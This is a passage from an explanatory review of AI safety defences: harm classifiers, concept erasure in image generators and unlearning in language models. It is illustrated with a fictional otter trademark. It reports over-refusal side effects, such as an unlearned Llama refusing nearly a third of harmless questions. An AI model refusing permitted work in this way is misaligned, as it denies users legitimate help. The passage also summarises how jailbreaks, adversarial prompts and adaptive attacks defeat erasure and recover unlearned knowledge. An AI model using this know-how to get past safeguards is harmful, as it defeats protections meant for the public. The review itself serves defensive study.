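Suppose a disguised text gets a harm score of 0.1 and four paraphrases of it get 0.8 each. The plain average of the five scores is 0.66, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the text, even though it would have passed on its own score.

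The adversarial training alternates between two steps. The developers generate attacks and train the classifiers while keeping the weighting system fixed, then train the weighting system while keeping the classifiers fixed. They use separate data for each step, because a weighting system trained on the classifiers' own training examples would rely too heavily on those classifiers. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on collections of hate speech, rumours and extremist content. The method requires extra computation for every message, harmless or not, because a language model has to paraphrase the message and several classifiers have to score each version.

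The method assumes that the classifiers would have caught the text before the attacker changed it, so it adds little protection against kinds of harm their labels don't cover.

### Known attacks, new attacks and unlabelled harm

Suppose the Pondo company also runs a chatbot and forbids it to write stories about the otter. The company could collect requests for such stories, generate paraphrases and embedding attacks, and train the chatbot to refuse. The chatbot should then refuse most misspelled, reworded or persuasive requests for Pondo stories, including many the company never generated, because they are variants of attacks it was trained on.

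The chatbot would be less reliable if a user began with an unnamed otter and added Pondo's features over ten messages. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds that attacks over several rounds are among the most effective, partly because safety training data consists mostly of short, single exchanges. The company could add long conversations to its training data, but it would first have to find examples and then retrain the chatbot.

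Training on more attacks wouldn't help with a harm the company has not labelled. If a second trademark owner complains about a cartoon badger, the chatbot won't have been trained to refuse even a plain request for a badger story, because every refusal in its training concerned Pondo. Circuit breakers have the same limitation because they need examples of the output they are meant to disrupt. In either case, the company would have to write new examples and retrain the model.

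## Can an image generator be made to forget a concept?

A diffusion model draws a picture for every prompt it receives, so it can't refuse a request for Pondo the otter as a chatbot can. Concept erasure therefore has to change what the model draws in response. In published tests, erasure usually prevents most of the forbidden pictures that plain prompts would otherwise produce. Protection against adversarial prompts ranges from strong to almost none, and several of the more thorough methods make harmless pictures worse.

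### Training the model away from a name

Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It retrains the denoising network on the name of the concept and needs no collection of forbidden pictures, because the model's own predictions supply the training signal. For Pondo, each training step would work as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the original network estimates the noise in a half-finished picture without any prompt.
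2. The same copy estimates the noise again, this time with the prompt "Pondo".
3. The difference between the two estimates shows how the name changes the drawing. ESD subtracts a multiple of this difference from the estimate without a prompt.
4. The network in training learns to give the result as its own estimate when the prompt is "Pondo".

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the target as

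ε₀(z) − η[ε₀(z | c) − ε₀(z)],

where ε₀ is the frozen network's estimate, z is the noisy picture, c is the encoded name and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training minimises the squared distance between this target and the new network's estimate for c. Suppose that for one number in the picture the frozen network estimates 0.20 without a prompt and 0.50 with "Pondo". With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the name now pushes the drawing away from Pondo by as much as it used to push towards him. Many erasure methods add a second loss that keeps the estimates for unrelated prompts close to the original ones.

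ESD trains on one name, and the effect may not extend to other words for the same thing. Li and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity" from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and compared the model's noise estimates before and after. The estimates changed considerably for "nudity" and "naked" but only a little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The erased model still produced nudity for 20.4 percent of a set of sexual prompts that no attack had altered. A company that used ESD on the word "Pondo" could expect the same problem with a prompt describing an otter in a yellow raincoat.

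### Solving for new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), published in 2024, replaces the training with a calculation. It edits the cross-attention layers, where the denoising network combines the developing picture with the encoded prompt. Each layer multiplies the encoded prompt by two weight matrices to produce keys, which help determine where things appear in the picture, and values, which determine what they look like.

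Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, set out the objective for one such matrix W. Let D be the difference between the encoding of the concept to erase and the encoding of its replacement, such as "Pondo" minus "otter". Let P contain the encodings of concepts to preserve. The edit Δ should minimise

‖(W + Δ)D‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

The first term is zero when the edited layer treats "Pondo" exactly like "otter". The second is zero when the layer's output for the preserved concepts doesn't change, and λ sets the balance. Both terms are quadratic in Δ, so setting the derivative to zero gives a linear equation with the solution

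Δ = −WDDᵀ(DDᵀ + λPPᵀ)⁻¹,

provided that the matrix in brackets has an inverse. A computer can find this without any training steps.

The solution is a compromise whenever the erased and preserved concepts overlap. If W, D and P were single numbers, the edit would leave a fraction λP²/(D² + λP²) of the original difference between "Pondo" and "otter", which is half when D² = λP². Raising λ protects other otters better but leaves more of Pondo.

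HOSE, Wei and colleagues' method, permits edits only in directions where the preserved encodings vary little. It sets the threshold for this variation separately for shallow, middle and deep layers. In a test on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with I2P prompts, an automatic detector found 560 nude body parts in the original model's pictures. A strict threshold in all layers reduced this to 178, and a loose one to 54.

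The loose threshold also made ordinary pictures worse. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better, and values are comparable only within one test. The original model scored 32.6, the strict threshold 31.3 and the loose threshold 40.3. HOSE's mixed thresholds gave 116 body parts and an FID of 34.9, while UCE gave 159 and 38.6, and ESD gave 147 and 45.2.

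### Moving the text encoder's output

Developers can also edit the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, NeurIPS 2025) introduces one such method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES). To catch prompts that only imply sexual content, DES trains on 6,911 pairs of sexual and harmless prompts instead of one forbidden word.

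Before training, DES chooses a new place for each sexual prompt's encoding. It searches the harmless encodings for the one least similar to the sexual prompt. Even these harmless encodings turned out to resemble the encoding of "nudity" slightly, so DES subtracts a multiple of the "nudity" direction to get the final target t. Training then combines three losses:

- The unsafe loss, 1 − cos(u, t), moves the encoding u of a sexual prompt towards its target.
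- The safe loss keeps each harmless prompt's encoding close to its original position. It holds encodings firmly if they have little in common with "nudity" and gives borderline ones more freedom to move.
- The neutralising loss moves the encoding of the word "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt, so that an attacker who extracts the word's meaning from the encoder gets nothing useful.

The training takes about 90 seconds and doesn't slow down the finished generator. Ahn and Jung compared DES with other methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using I2P prompts and an automatic nudity detector. The table includes AdvUnlearn, an adversarially trained form of erasure. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

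| Method | All body parts detected | Without feet, bellies and armpits | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 851 | 369 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| UCE | 216 | 79 | 17.0 | 26.2 |
| ESD | 105 | 28 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27 | 4 | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| DES | 16 | 1 | 15.4 | 25.5 |

More than half of the body parts detected in the original model's pictures were feet, bellies or armpits, which many operators would allow. Not counting those, DES left one body part and ESD left 28. The DES pictures had a better FID than the original model's but matched their prompts slightly less well.

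Ahn and Jung also tested adversarial prompts. They report that attacks aimed at producing nudity succeeded 0.52 percent of the time overall on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 9.47 percent on FLUX.1. The FLUX.1 rate is 76.5 percent lower than that of the best earlier method, but about one attack in eleven still worked.

The company could write several thousand descriptions of Pondo the otter that never use his name and pair them with harmless prompts. DES would then move the descriptions as well as the name, which ESD and UCE would not do if given only the name. The encoder would learn from the pairs which descriptions count as Pondo, so the company would have to decide how many of his features a description needs.

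### Blocking a route or removing the concept

People normally request a picture of a concept by name. An edit can stop the name from producing the concept while leaving the network able to draw it. If the concept were fully removed, no input would produce it. If the Pondo company has only blocked the name, "Pondo" produces an ordinary otter, but a description, an invented-word prompt or a different starting noise may still produce Pondo.

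DES clearly blocks a route to the concept, since it edits the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. Anyone who pairs that network with an unedited text encoder gets the old behaviour back. ESD and UCE change the denoising network, but they train or solve for a few prompts, and success on those doesn't show what the network would do with others.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on erasing concepts from image generators. One study found that models could still produce an erased concept from specially chosen starting noise that was about as probable as ordinary noise. Another distinguished methods that disrupt the model's guidance towards a concept from methods that make the concept less likely to appear. No finite test can prove that a concept is gone, because a tester can try only some of the possible prompts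 and starting noise patterns.

### Erased concepts that return by chance

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested whether erased nudity comes back without any attack. A number called the seed determines the random noise from which a picture starts. Researchers often test erasure with one fixed seed per prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran 200 prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4, first with the fixed seed and then with 20 random seeds each. They counted a picture as a failure if an automatic detector scored it above 0.5 for nudity.

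The last column of the table covers only prompts that gave a safe picture with the fixed seed, and shows how often they gave nudity with other seeds. The SalUn method retrains only the weights most closely connected with the concept.

| Method | Failures, fixed seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures after a safe first picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
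| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The failure rates with fixed and random seeds are nearly the same, so the fixed seed gives a fair estimate of how often the model fails. But one safe picture is weak evidence that its prompt is safe. If every prompt that passed the first test of ESD had a 7 percent chance of failing on each new picture, a user who generated ten pictures would have a 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52 percent chance of seeing nudity at least once. The true average is probably lower, because failures are likely to cluster in certain prompts. Even so, an ordinary user who generates a few more pictures may get a forbidden one without trying to.

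The automatic detector may also have missed some failures. Five people labelled 2,000 pictures per method, made from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each, and found nudity in 24.0 percent of the ESD pictures and 49.7 percent of the UCE pictures. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe the human and automatic results as closely aligned. UCE fails more often than ESD in both, but the failure rate for ESD is almost twice as high in the human results as in the automatic ones.

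Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the failures to the way erasure methods choose their training noise. These methods draw starting noise at random, so many training steps go to starting points from which the concept wouldn't have appeared anyway. The proposed remedy generates a picture from each of 20 starting points, has a classifier score the pictures for nudity, and trains on the four with the highest scores. It also gives each picture a weight of

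A / (Z + γ),

where A is its score, Z is the average score of the 20 pictures and γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The training therefore concentrates on whatever still produces nudity.

With this change, ESD's failures over 20 seeds fell from 510 to 201 out of 4,000, by the automatic count. For ACE, another erasure method, they fell from 491 to 60. ESD's training time rose from about four and a half hours to about seven and a half on one data-centre processor.

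The gains were smaller on newer generators. The original FLUX.1 model produced nudity in 1,554 of 4,000 pictures. EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for that kind of model, reduced this to 1,002. The new sampling reduced it to 703, so nearly 18 percent of the pictures still contained nudity even though nobody had disguised the prompts.

### Erased models under attack

Researchers usually test erasure with automated attacks that search for a new prompt that still produces the old concept. Two of the most common, Prompting4Debugging (P4D) and UnlearnDiffAtk, use the erased model's internal calculations to guide the search, so they mainly show what someone who has downloaded the weights could do. Ring-A-Bell doesn't need this access and is closer to what a user of a public service could try.

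Wei and colleagues erased nudity and violence together from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested the results with two of these attacks. The table gives the number of nude body parts detected and the share of pictures judged harmful, their measure of violence. The RECE method repeatedly finds and removes what is left of a concept after an edit.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell: body parts | Ring-A-Bell: harmful | P4D: body parts | P4D: harmful |
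|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 231 | 44.4% | 70 | 2.48% |
| ESD | 46 | 36.4% | 22 | 1.92% |
| UCE | 73 | 13.6% | 34 | 0.99% |
| RECE | 26 | 11.0% | 14 | 0.69% |
| HOSE | 19 | 20.0% | 19 | 0.95% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that HOSE resists attacks better than existing methods. HOSE had the lowest count of body parts under Ring-A-Bell, but RECE did better on the other three measures. The P4D result for violence is also a weak test of any defence, because only 2.48 percent of the unprotected model's pictures were harmful.

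ESD was better than UCE at suppressing nudity but much worse at suppressing violence under Ring-A-Bell. Wei and colleagues suggest that violence is harder to erase because it has no fixed appearance and the model represents it in many places. They offer this explanation for HOSE's weak result under Ring-A-Bell, but it would also apply to ESD. A cartoon character should be easier to erase in this respect, because every picture of Pondo has roughly the same face and coat.

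### Putting the attack into the training

AdvUnlearn, published in 2024, combines erasure with adversarial training. Its inner search looks for an encoded prompt c* that makes the erased network behave as the original did when asked for the concept. In symbols, c* minimises

‖ε(z | c*) − ε₀(z | c)‖²,

where ε is the network in training and ε₀ is the original. The outer step then erases c* instead of the plain name c.

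Li and colleagues argue that this solves only half the problem. ESD's target formula pushes the model away from the word the developer chose, such as "nudity". If that word lies at the edge of a group of related meanings, pushing away from it may leave the centre intact. Their method, AEGIS (unrelated to the look-alike defence of the same name described earlier), searches for a second encoding, c′, that should lie closer to the centre, and replaces c with c′ in ESD's target formula. The training then has two searches, one for the prompt to erase and one for the meaning to move away from.

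AEGIS also tries to protect other concepts by keeping the weights close to their original values. It doesn't use a set of harmless prompts for this, because no such set could represent every concept the model has learned. When a training step would move the weights further from their original values, AEGIS removes a fraction ω of the part of the step that points directly away from those values. The fraction starts at 0, so that erasure comes first, and rises towards 1 during training.

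Li and colleagues used each of these methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and compared the results. All the methods edited the denoising network. The attack columns show the share of test prompts for which the attack produced nudity.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% | 17.1 | 30.9 |
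| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 | 29.0 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 | 28.7 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 | 30.3 |

ESD and UCE gave little protection against attackers with access to the weights. AdvUnlearn did only slightly better than ESD, and its pictures were worse and matched their prompts less well. SalUn stopped most attacks but doubled the FID. AEGIS was the most resistant, and its FID was only 0.7 above the original model's. Most of AEGIS's advantage over AdvUnlearn comes from the second search, since UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS 52.1 percent of the time when that search was removed.

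The version of AdvUnlearn that edits the text encoder did much better than the version with the poor result. Ahn and Jung report an attack success rate of 0.52 percent for DES on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 63.9 percent lower than AdvUnlearn's, which implies a rate of about 1.4 percent for AdvUnlearn. The tests of the two versions used different prompts, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of component matters. Editing the text encoder with AdvUnlearn also lowered the quality of the pictures, raising the FID from 16.6 to 18.9 and reducing the CLIP score from 26.5 to 23.8.

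The results also depend on the concept and the generator:

| Concept and generator | Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | AdvUnlearn | 58% | 38% | 30% | 19.4 |
| Van Gogh's style, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | AEGIS | 36% | 12% | 10% | 17.3 |
| Churches, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | AdvUnlearn | 62% | 58% | 30% | 20.3 |
| Churches, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.1 |
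| Nudity, Stable Diffusion v2.1 | AdvUnlearn | 74.7% | 58.5% | 35.2% | 19.7 |
| Nudity, Stable Diffusion v2.1 | AEGIS | 35.9% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 17.1 |

AEGIS was about three times as vulnerable on Stable Diffusion v2.1 as on v1.4, even though the developers of v2.1 had already filtered sexual pictures from its training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data make concepts harder to separate. These experiments did not include a model from FLUX.1's generation, so they provide little evidence about current models.

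An unlearning method can also lower the attack success rate by making the generator draw almost everything badly, including the concept it was meant to forget. A method called Scissorhands reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate for churches to zero, better than AEGIS, but its FID was 68.0, which indicates poor picture quality.

Results from other laboratories only partly agree. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured a 76.4 percent success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD on Stable Diffusion v1.4, close to the 73.2 percent that Li and colleagues report. But for RECELER, which adds small eraser modules to the network, the two groups report 19.1 and 64.8 percent for the same attack, concept and generator. Differences in test prompts or settings may explain the gap. Until an independent group repeats the AEGIS tests, the only evidence for its low rates comes from its developers.

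### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Wei and colleagues erased five kinds of object from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time, and checked whether the model could still draw the other four. Erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, lowered its detection rate by 63.9 percentage points, but also lowered the rates for churches and cassette players by 11.1 points each. They suggest that the edit suppressed things the model associates with the fish, such as repeated textures and watery backgrounds. The percentages are consistent with about 36 pictures per object, so a drop of 11.1 points would be only four pictures.

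Komaei Koma and colleagues ran a larger test on the same generator, with ten kinds of object and 500 pictures of each. A separate image classifier recognised the original model's objects 78.2 percent of the time on average. After ESD erased an object, the classifier recognised it only 1.2 percent of the time, but recognition of the other nine also fell, to 70.7 percent. Erasing chain saws did the most damage, reducing recognition of the other objects from 79.6 to 64.9 percent. UCE reduced recognition of the erased objects to 2.6 percent with no measurable harm to the rest, although it left nudity in about a third of the pictures in the seed test.

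Erasing a concept can do more damage to similar concepts than to unrelated ones. In a test with artistic styles, ESD erased Monet's style almost completely, but a classifier then recognised the model's other styles only 66.6 percent of the time. Averaged across ten erased styles, that rate was 81.3 percent for ESD and 98.0 percent for ACE.

The harmless concept closest to nudity is a clothed person. Komaei Koma and colleagues removed the explicit words from prompts for nudity, so that "a nude person" became "a person". The original model's CLIP score on these prompts was 24.7. It fell to 24.1 with UCE, 22.1 with ESD and 20.0 with SalUn, the method that had left the least nudity. A generator may therefore stop drawing nudity partly because it has become worse at following prompts about people.

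The cause may lie in how a network stores concepts. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, point out that a single unit in a network often takes part in representing several unrelated things, so weakening it for one concept weakens it for the others. Their method tries to find a smaller target:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, splits the activity of a cross-attention block into many features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name.
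2. The developers find the block and the features most closely connected with the concept.
3. They suppress those features and calculate what the block's output would have been without them.
4. They train the block to give the corrected output by itself, after which the generator no longer needs the autoencoder.

The fourth step avoids the drawbacks of methods that keep the extra component and suppress the features while each picture is forming. Someone who downloads the model can remove such a component, and in tests on SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator, three such methods increased the time needed to generate a picture by 14 to 126 percent. Xiahou and colleagues report that, with plain prompts and one-step generation on SDXL-Turbo, training the block raised the rate of successful forgetting by an average of 36.3 percentage points over the best rival across four concepts. They also report that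 the method preserves image quality and resists adversarial prompts.

The concepts closest to the Pondo company's character are otters, raincoats and other cartoon animals in clothes. An edit that reliably stops the generator from drawing Pondo from a description will probably change some of these too, since a generic otter in a yellow raincoat already looks very much like him. An illustrator who asks for one may get a raincoat without an otter, or a badly drawn otter. Unlike a user whose request a filter refuses, the illustrator sees only a poor picture and can't tell that a trademark is the reason. The company won't find out either unless it tests otters and raincoats separately, because the average quality of thousands of mostly unrelated pictures hardly changes when a few related ones get worse.

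## Does removing dangerous knowledge from a language model stop jailbreaks?

A jailbreak prompt can lead a language model to ignore its refusal training, but it can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. This is the main argument for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which reasons that a jailbroken model without hazardous knowledge would be little help to someone planning an attack. In published tests, unlearning makes models much harder to jailbreak with prompts. But the knowledge may not be gone, because researchers have recovered much of it from models that had supposedly forgotten it.

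Developers can use unlearning to suppress harmful answers or to remove the facts behind them. To stop its chatbot from writing stories about Pondo the otter, the Pondo company could make such stories very unlikely without removing the chatbot's information about him, or it could try to remove all of that information. Li and colleagues' argument applies only to the second approach, because a chatbot that retains information about Pondo might still write about him if a user found the right prompt.

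### Three ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training makes the texts in the training data more likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, makes the texts that the model should forget less likely. It lowers log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer y after a request x. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training pushes just as hard after the answer has become extremely unlikely. Yuan, Jin and colleagues warn in their 2025 conference paper *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* that the model can quickly deteriorate and produce incoherent text.

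Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the push as the answer becomes less likely. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original and minimises

log(1 + r^β), where r = P(y | x) / P₀(y | x).

Here r = P/P₀, where P is the model's current probability for the harmful answer and P₀ is the original model's. The push on log P is proportional to r^β / (1 + r^β), where β is a constant. With β = 1, the push falls to about 18 percent of its starting value when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2 percent when it is a hundredth as likely.

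Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li and colleagues, trains on the model's activations instead of its output. It uses one set of texts to forget and another to retain, and minimises

E_forget ‖h′ − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h′ − h‖².

Here h is the original model's activation for a token at a chosen layer, and h′ is the activation in the model being trained. The vector u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training, and the constant c sets how large the activations should become. The first term moves the activations on hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, which later layers can't use. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

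Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from GitHub as the texts to forget, and Wikipedia articles as the texts to retain. They tested the resulting model on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information, such as its precursors or components, so that the test doesn't help an attacker. The researchers didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general ability.

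| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. If a model guesses at random whenever it can't answer a question, a score of s means that it can answer (s − 0.25) / 0.75 of the questions without guessing. By this estimate, Yi-34B could answer 67 percent of the biology questions without guessing before RMU and 8 percent afterwards. Developers of newer methods still use this test. For example, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports scores close to chance on hazardous questions.

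Zephyr's average score on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, fell only slightly, but its losses were larger in subjects close to the removed knowledge. It lost introductory virology and much of its basic computer security, while keeping its college biology and computer science. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could give approved virologists and security professionals access to the original model.

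According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), RMU and similar methods can also make a model misbehave when a harmless question contains a single token from the material to forget. The paper proposes adding random noise during training to prevent this. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to the features they represent, and proposes a more selective version.

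### From theft to bomb-making

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that a model that unlearns instructions for theft may also stop giving instructions for making a bomb, even though no training example mentioned bombs. They call this spread to other harmful answers the ripple effect. Without it, unlearning would be of limited use, because no developer can list every harmful answer.

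The experiment used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the jailbreak test described earlier:

1. The researchers chose 100 requests at random for training and kept the other 100 for testing.
2. For each training request, they generated a harmful answer to unlearn and a refusal to learn. None of the training requests contained a jailbreak.
3. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability.
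4. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with several methods, then attacked the models with both sets of requests.

Their own method, Safe Unlearning, uses NPO on the harmful answers and ordinary training on the refusals and conversations. The table gives attack success rates on the 100 unseen requests. Its last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions from XSTest, the over-refusal test.

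| Model and training | Hand-written jailbreaks | Searched string | Rewriting by a language model | Attacker supplies the start of the answer | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no defence | 74.2% | 87% | 73% | 92% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, refusal training only | 27.3% | 84% | 65% | 85% | 5.6% |
| Mistral, RMU | 14.6% | 23% | 52% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 5% | 26% | 0% | 7.2% |
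| Llama 3.1, no defence | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1, refusal training only | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1, RMU | 0.5% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1, Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% |

According to the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, attack success on unseen harmful questions fell from more than 70 percent to less than 10 percent. This is accurate for most of the attacks, but rewriting by a language model still succeeded against Mistral 26 percent of the time after Safe Unlearning and 52 percent after RMU. Safe Unlearning also made Llama refuse nearly a third of the harmless XSTest questions. The drop in attack success for Llama may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had also trained the undefended model on the ordinary conversations, which can weaken its existing safety training.

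Refusal training on the same 100 requests did far worse. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the models' internal states. Adding a jailbreak to a request greatly changes its internal representation, so a model that has learned to recognise the plain request may not recognise the disguised one. The harmful answers stay much the same, however, and the model represents answers to different harmful requests similarly, so unlearning some of them also affects others.

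Harmful answers also share steps and phrases. For example, instructions for several crimes may include a false identity document. After training, Llama was much less likely to begin an answer to a harmful request with a phrase such as "Here's a plan", but its probability of starting an answer about Japanese business etiquette with "Here" fell only from 93.4 to 92.8 percent.

Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to unseen requests rose from 1.71 to 589,000. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives each token, so this probability fell from about 58 percent to about two in a million.

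These results are good evidence that the models stopped giving harmful answers, but weaker evidence that they lost the facts in those answers. Zhang and colleagues define harmful knowledge as everything needed to produce a harmful response, including its opening words. They also asked the models 100 harmless questions on subjects related to the unlearned answers, and Llama still gave useful answers to 97 percent and Mistral to 99 percent. For example, Llama had unlearned instructions for contaminating a city's water but could still explain how a water supply works. An operator would want this, but it means the models still had many of the facts in the harmful answers.

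The ripple effect was weaker where the harm didn't depend on particular facts. There are many ways to write a false article about a historical atrocity, and unlearning a few of them leaves the rest. In another test of 240 harmful requests in 16 categories, many of the failures involved discrimination, hate and other harms that requests may only imply. Sorting people's profiles by nationality, for instance, can produce a biased result without any dangerous information. Other failures depended on context or policy, such as a request for how to build a chemical sprayer, which a farmer might need.

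### When the forgotten answer returns

Yuan and colleagues studied facts about real people and subjects, such as J.K. Rowling. In one example, an unlearned model can't say who wrote the Harry Potter books when a user asks directly, but names Rowling when the question describes places in the books.

They then used NPO to make ten versions of Llama 3 8B, each meant to forget a different subject, and searched automatically for strings that would bring the answers back when added to a question. They report recovering unlearned knowledge for 55.2 percent of questions, even when the attacker had access only to the original model.

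That figure makes the attack look stronger than it was. The results chart shows how much the wording of the model's answers overlapped with that of the correct answers on average, not how many facts the attack recovered. The unlearned models already scored about 40 percent without any attack, and the added strings raised this by at most about 15 points. Most of the 55 percent therefore came from knowledge that NPO had failed to suppress even before the attack.

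Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Latent Adversarial Unlearning, combines unlearning with the latent adversarial training described earlier. The inner search is for changes to one layer's activations that bring back the forgotten answer. Developers can add this search to gradient ascent or NPO. The table shows the effect on Llama 3 8B, measured by how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Neighbouring facts in the table are facts about related subjects that the model should keep.

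| Method | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9% | 87.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 79.8% |
| Gradient ascent with latent search | 57.2% | 74.0% |
| NPO | 40.3% | 75.1% |
| NPO with latent search | 15.5% | 63.3% |

The latent search made NPO forget much more and roughly halved the gain from adding the attack strings, but the model also lost more of the neighbouring facts. The loss was worst for gradient ascent on Llama 3.1, where the score on these facts fell from 72.0 percent in the original model to 41.4 percent without the search and 24.3 percent with it. Scores for reasoning and other general abilities changed little in most tests.

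In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that jailbreaks can work against unlearned models when applied carefully. They also report that adaptive attackers can recover most of the supposedly removed capabilities, including from models edited with the unlearning method RMU. They question whether unlearning has any advantage over ordinary safety training.

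Earlier evidence for RMU's resistance was thin. Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned Yi-34B with an automated search that ran for over seven hours and produced only gibberish, but they tried just two prompts, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, and these picked the right WMDP answers only slightly more often than chance. But they acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes so few layers. A post on the forum LessWrong makes the firmer claim in its title, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*.

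In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless describe the forgetting their method produces as irreversible. The method finds the tokens that contribute most to a harmful answer, locates the layer most responsible for them and calculates a change to its weights, much as UCE does for image generators. The researchers report lower attack success rates on several jailbreak benchmarks. These results can't establish that the forgetting is irreversible, because further training might still bring the harmful answers back.

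### Looking for suppressed knowledge

A developer who wants to know whether a fact is gone could run every known attack, but this is expensive and can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, instead look for signs of the knowledge in the model's activations:

1. They give the model a question about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and record its activations.
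2. They replace the identifying names in the question and record the activations again.
3. They subtract the second set from the first, which removes most of the effect of the wording and leaves the effect of the subject.
4. They repeat this for many questions and measure how closely the resulting directions agree.

If the model contains knowledge of the subject, different questions about it should move the activations in similar directions; otherwise, the directions should scatter. One measure of scatter is the average squared distance between the directions after scaling each to length 1. For two such directions a and b, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), which is 0 when they are the same and 2 when they are at right angles.

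In all ten language models tested, from three families, this measure was higher for invented authors, whom no model could have read about, than for Harry Potter. The average difference was 1.2. But the test used only 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about the invented authors, and the researchers measured each model at the layer where the two groups differed most.

They also compared the measure with the results of attacks on unlearned models. Across 44 or 45 training runs, attacks that put examples in the prompt tended to recover less of the removed knowledge from models with more scatter (a rank correlation of −0.51). For two other attacks, including one that searches for a string, more scatter on related measures was associated with more recovery (correlations of 0.45 and 0.48). A developer therefore can't treat scatter as a general safety score. The strongest correlations, about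 −0.85 and −0.89, came from an analysis of individual layers with only 11 to 15 runs.

The method did find a clear example of suppression. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's answers didn't overlap with the correct ones at all, but the directions in its activations agreed almost as closely as before. The model had stopped producing the answers but still represented the subject in much the same way. RMU disturbed the directions more, but Peleg and colleagues conclude that it didn't erase them either. Their unlearning tests covered Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, so they don't show whether the same is true of technical knowledge about weapons.

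### Leaving the knowledge out

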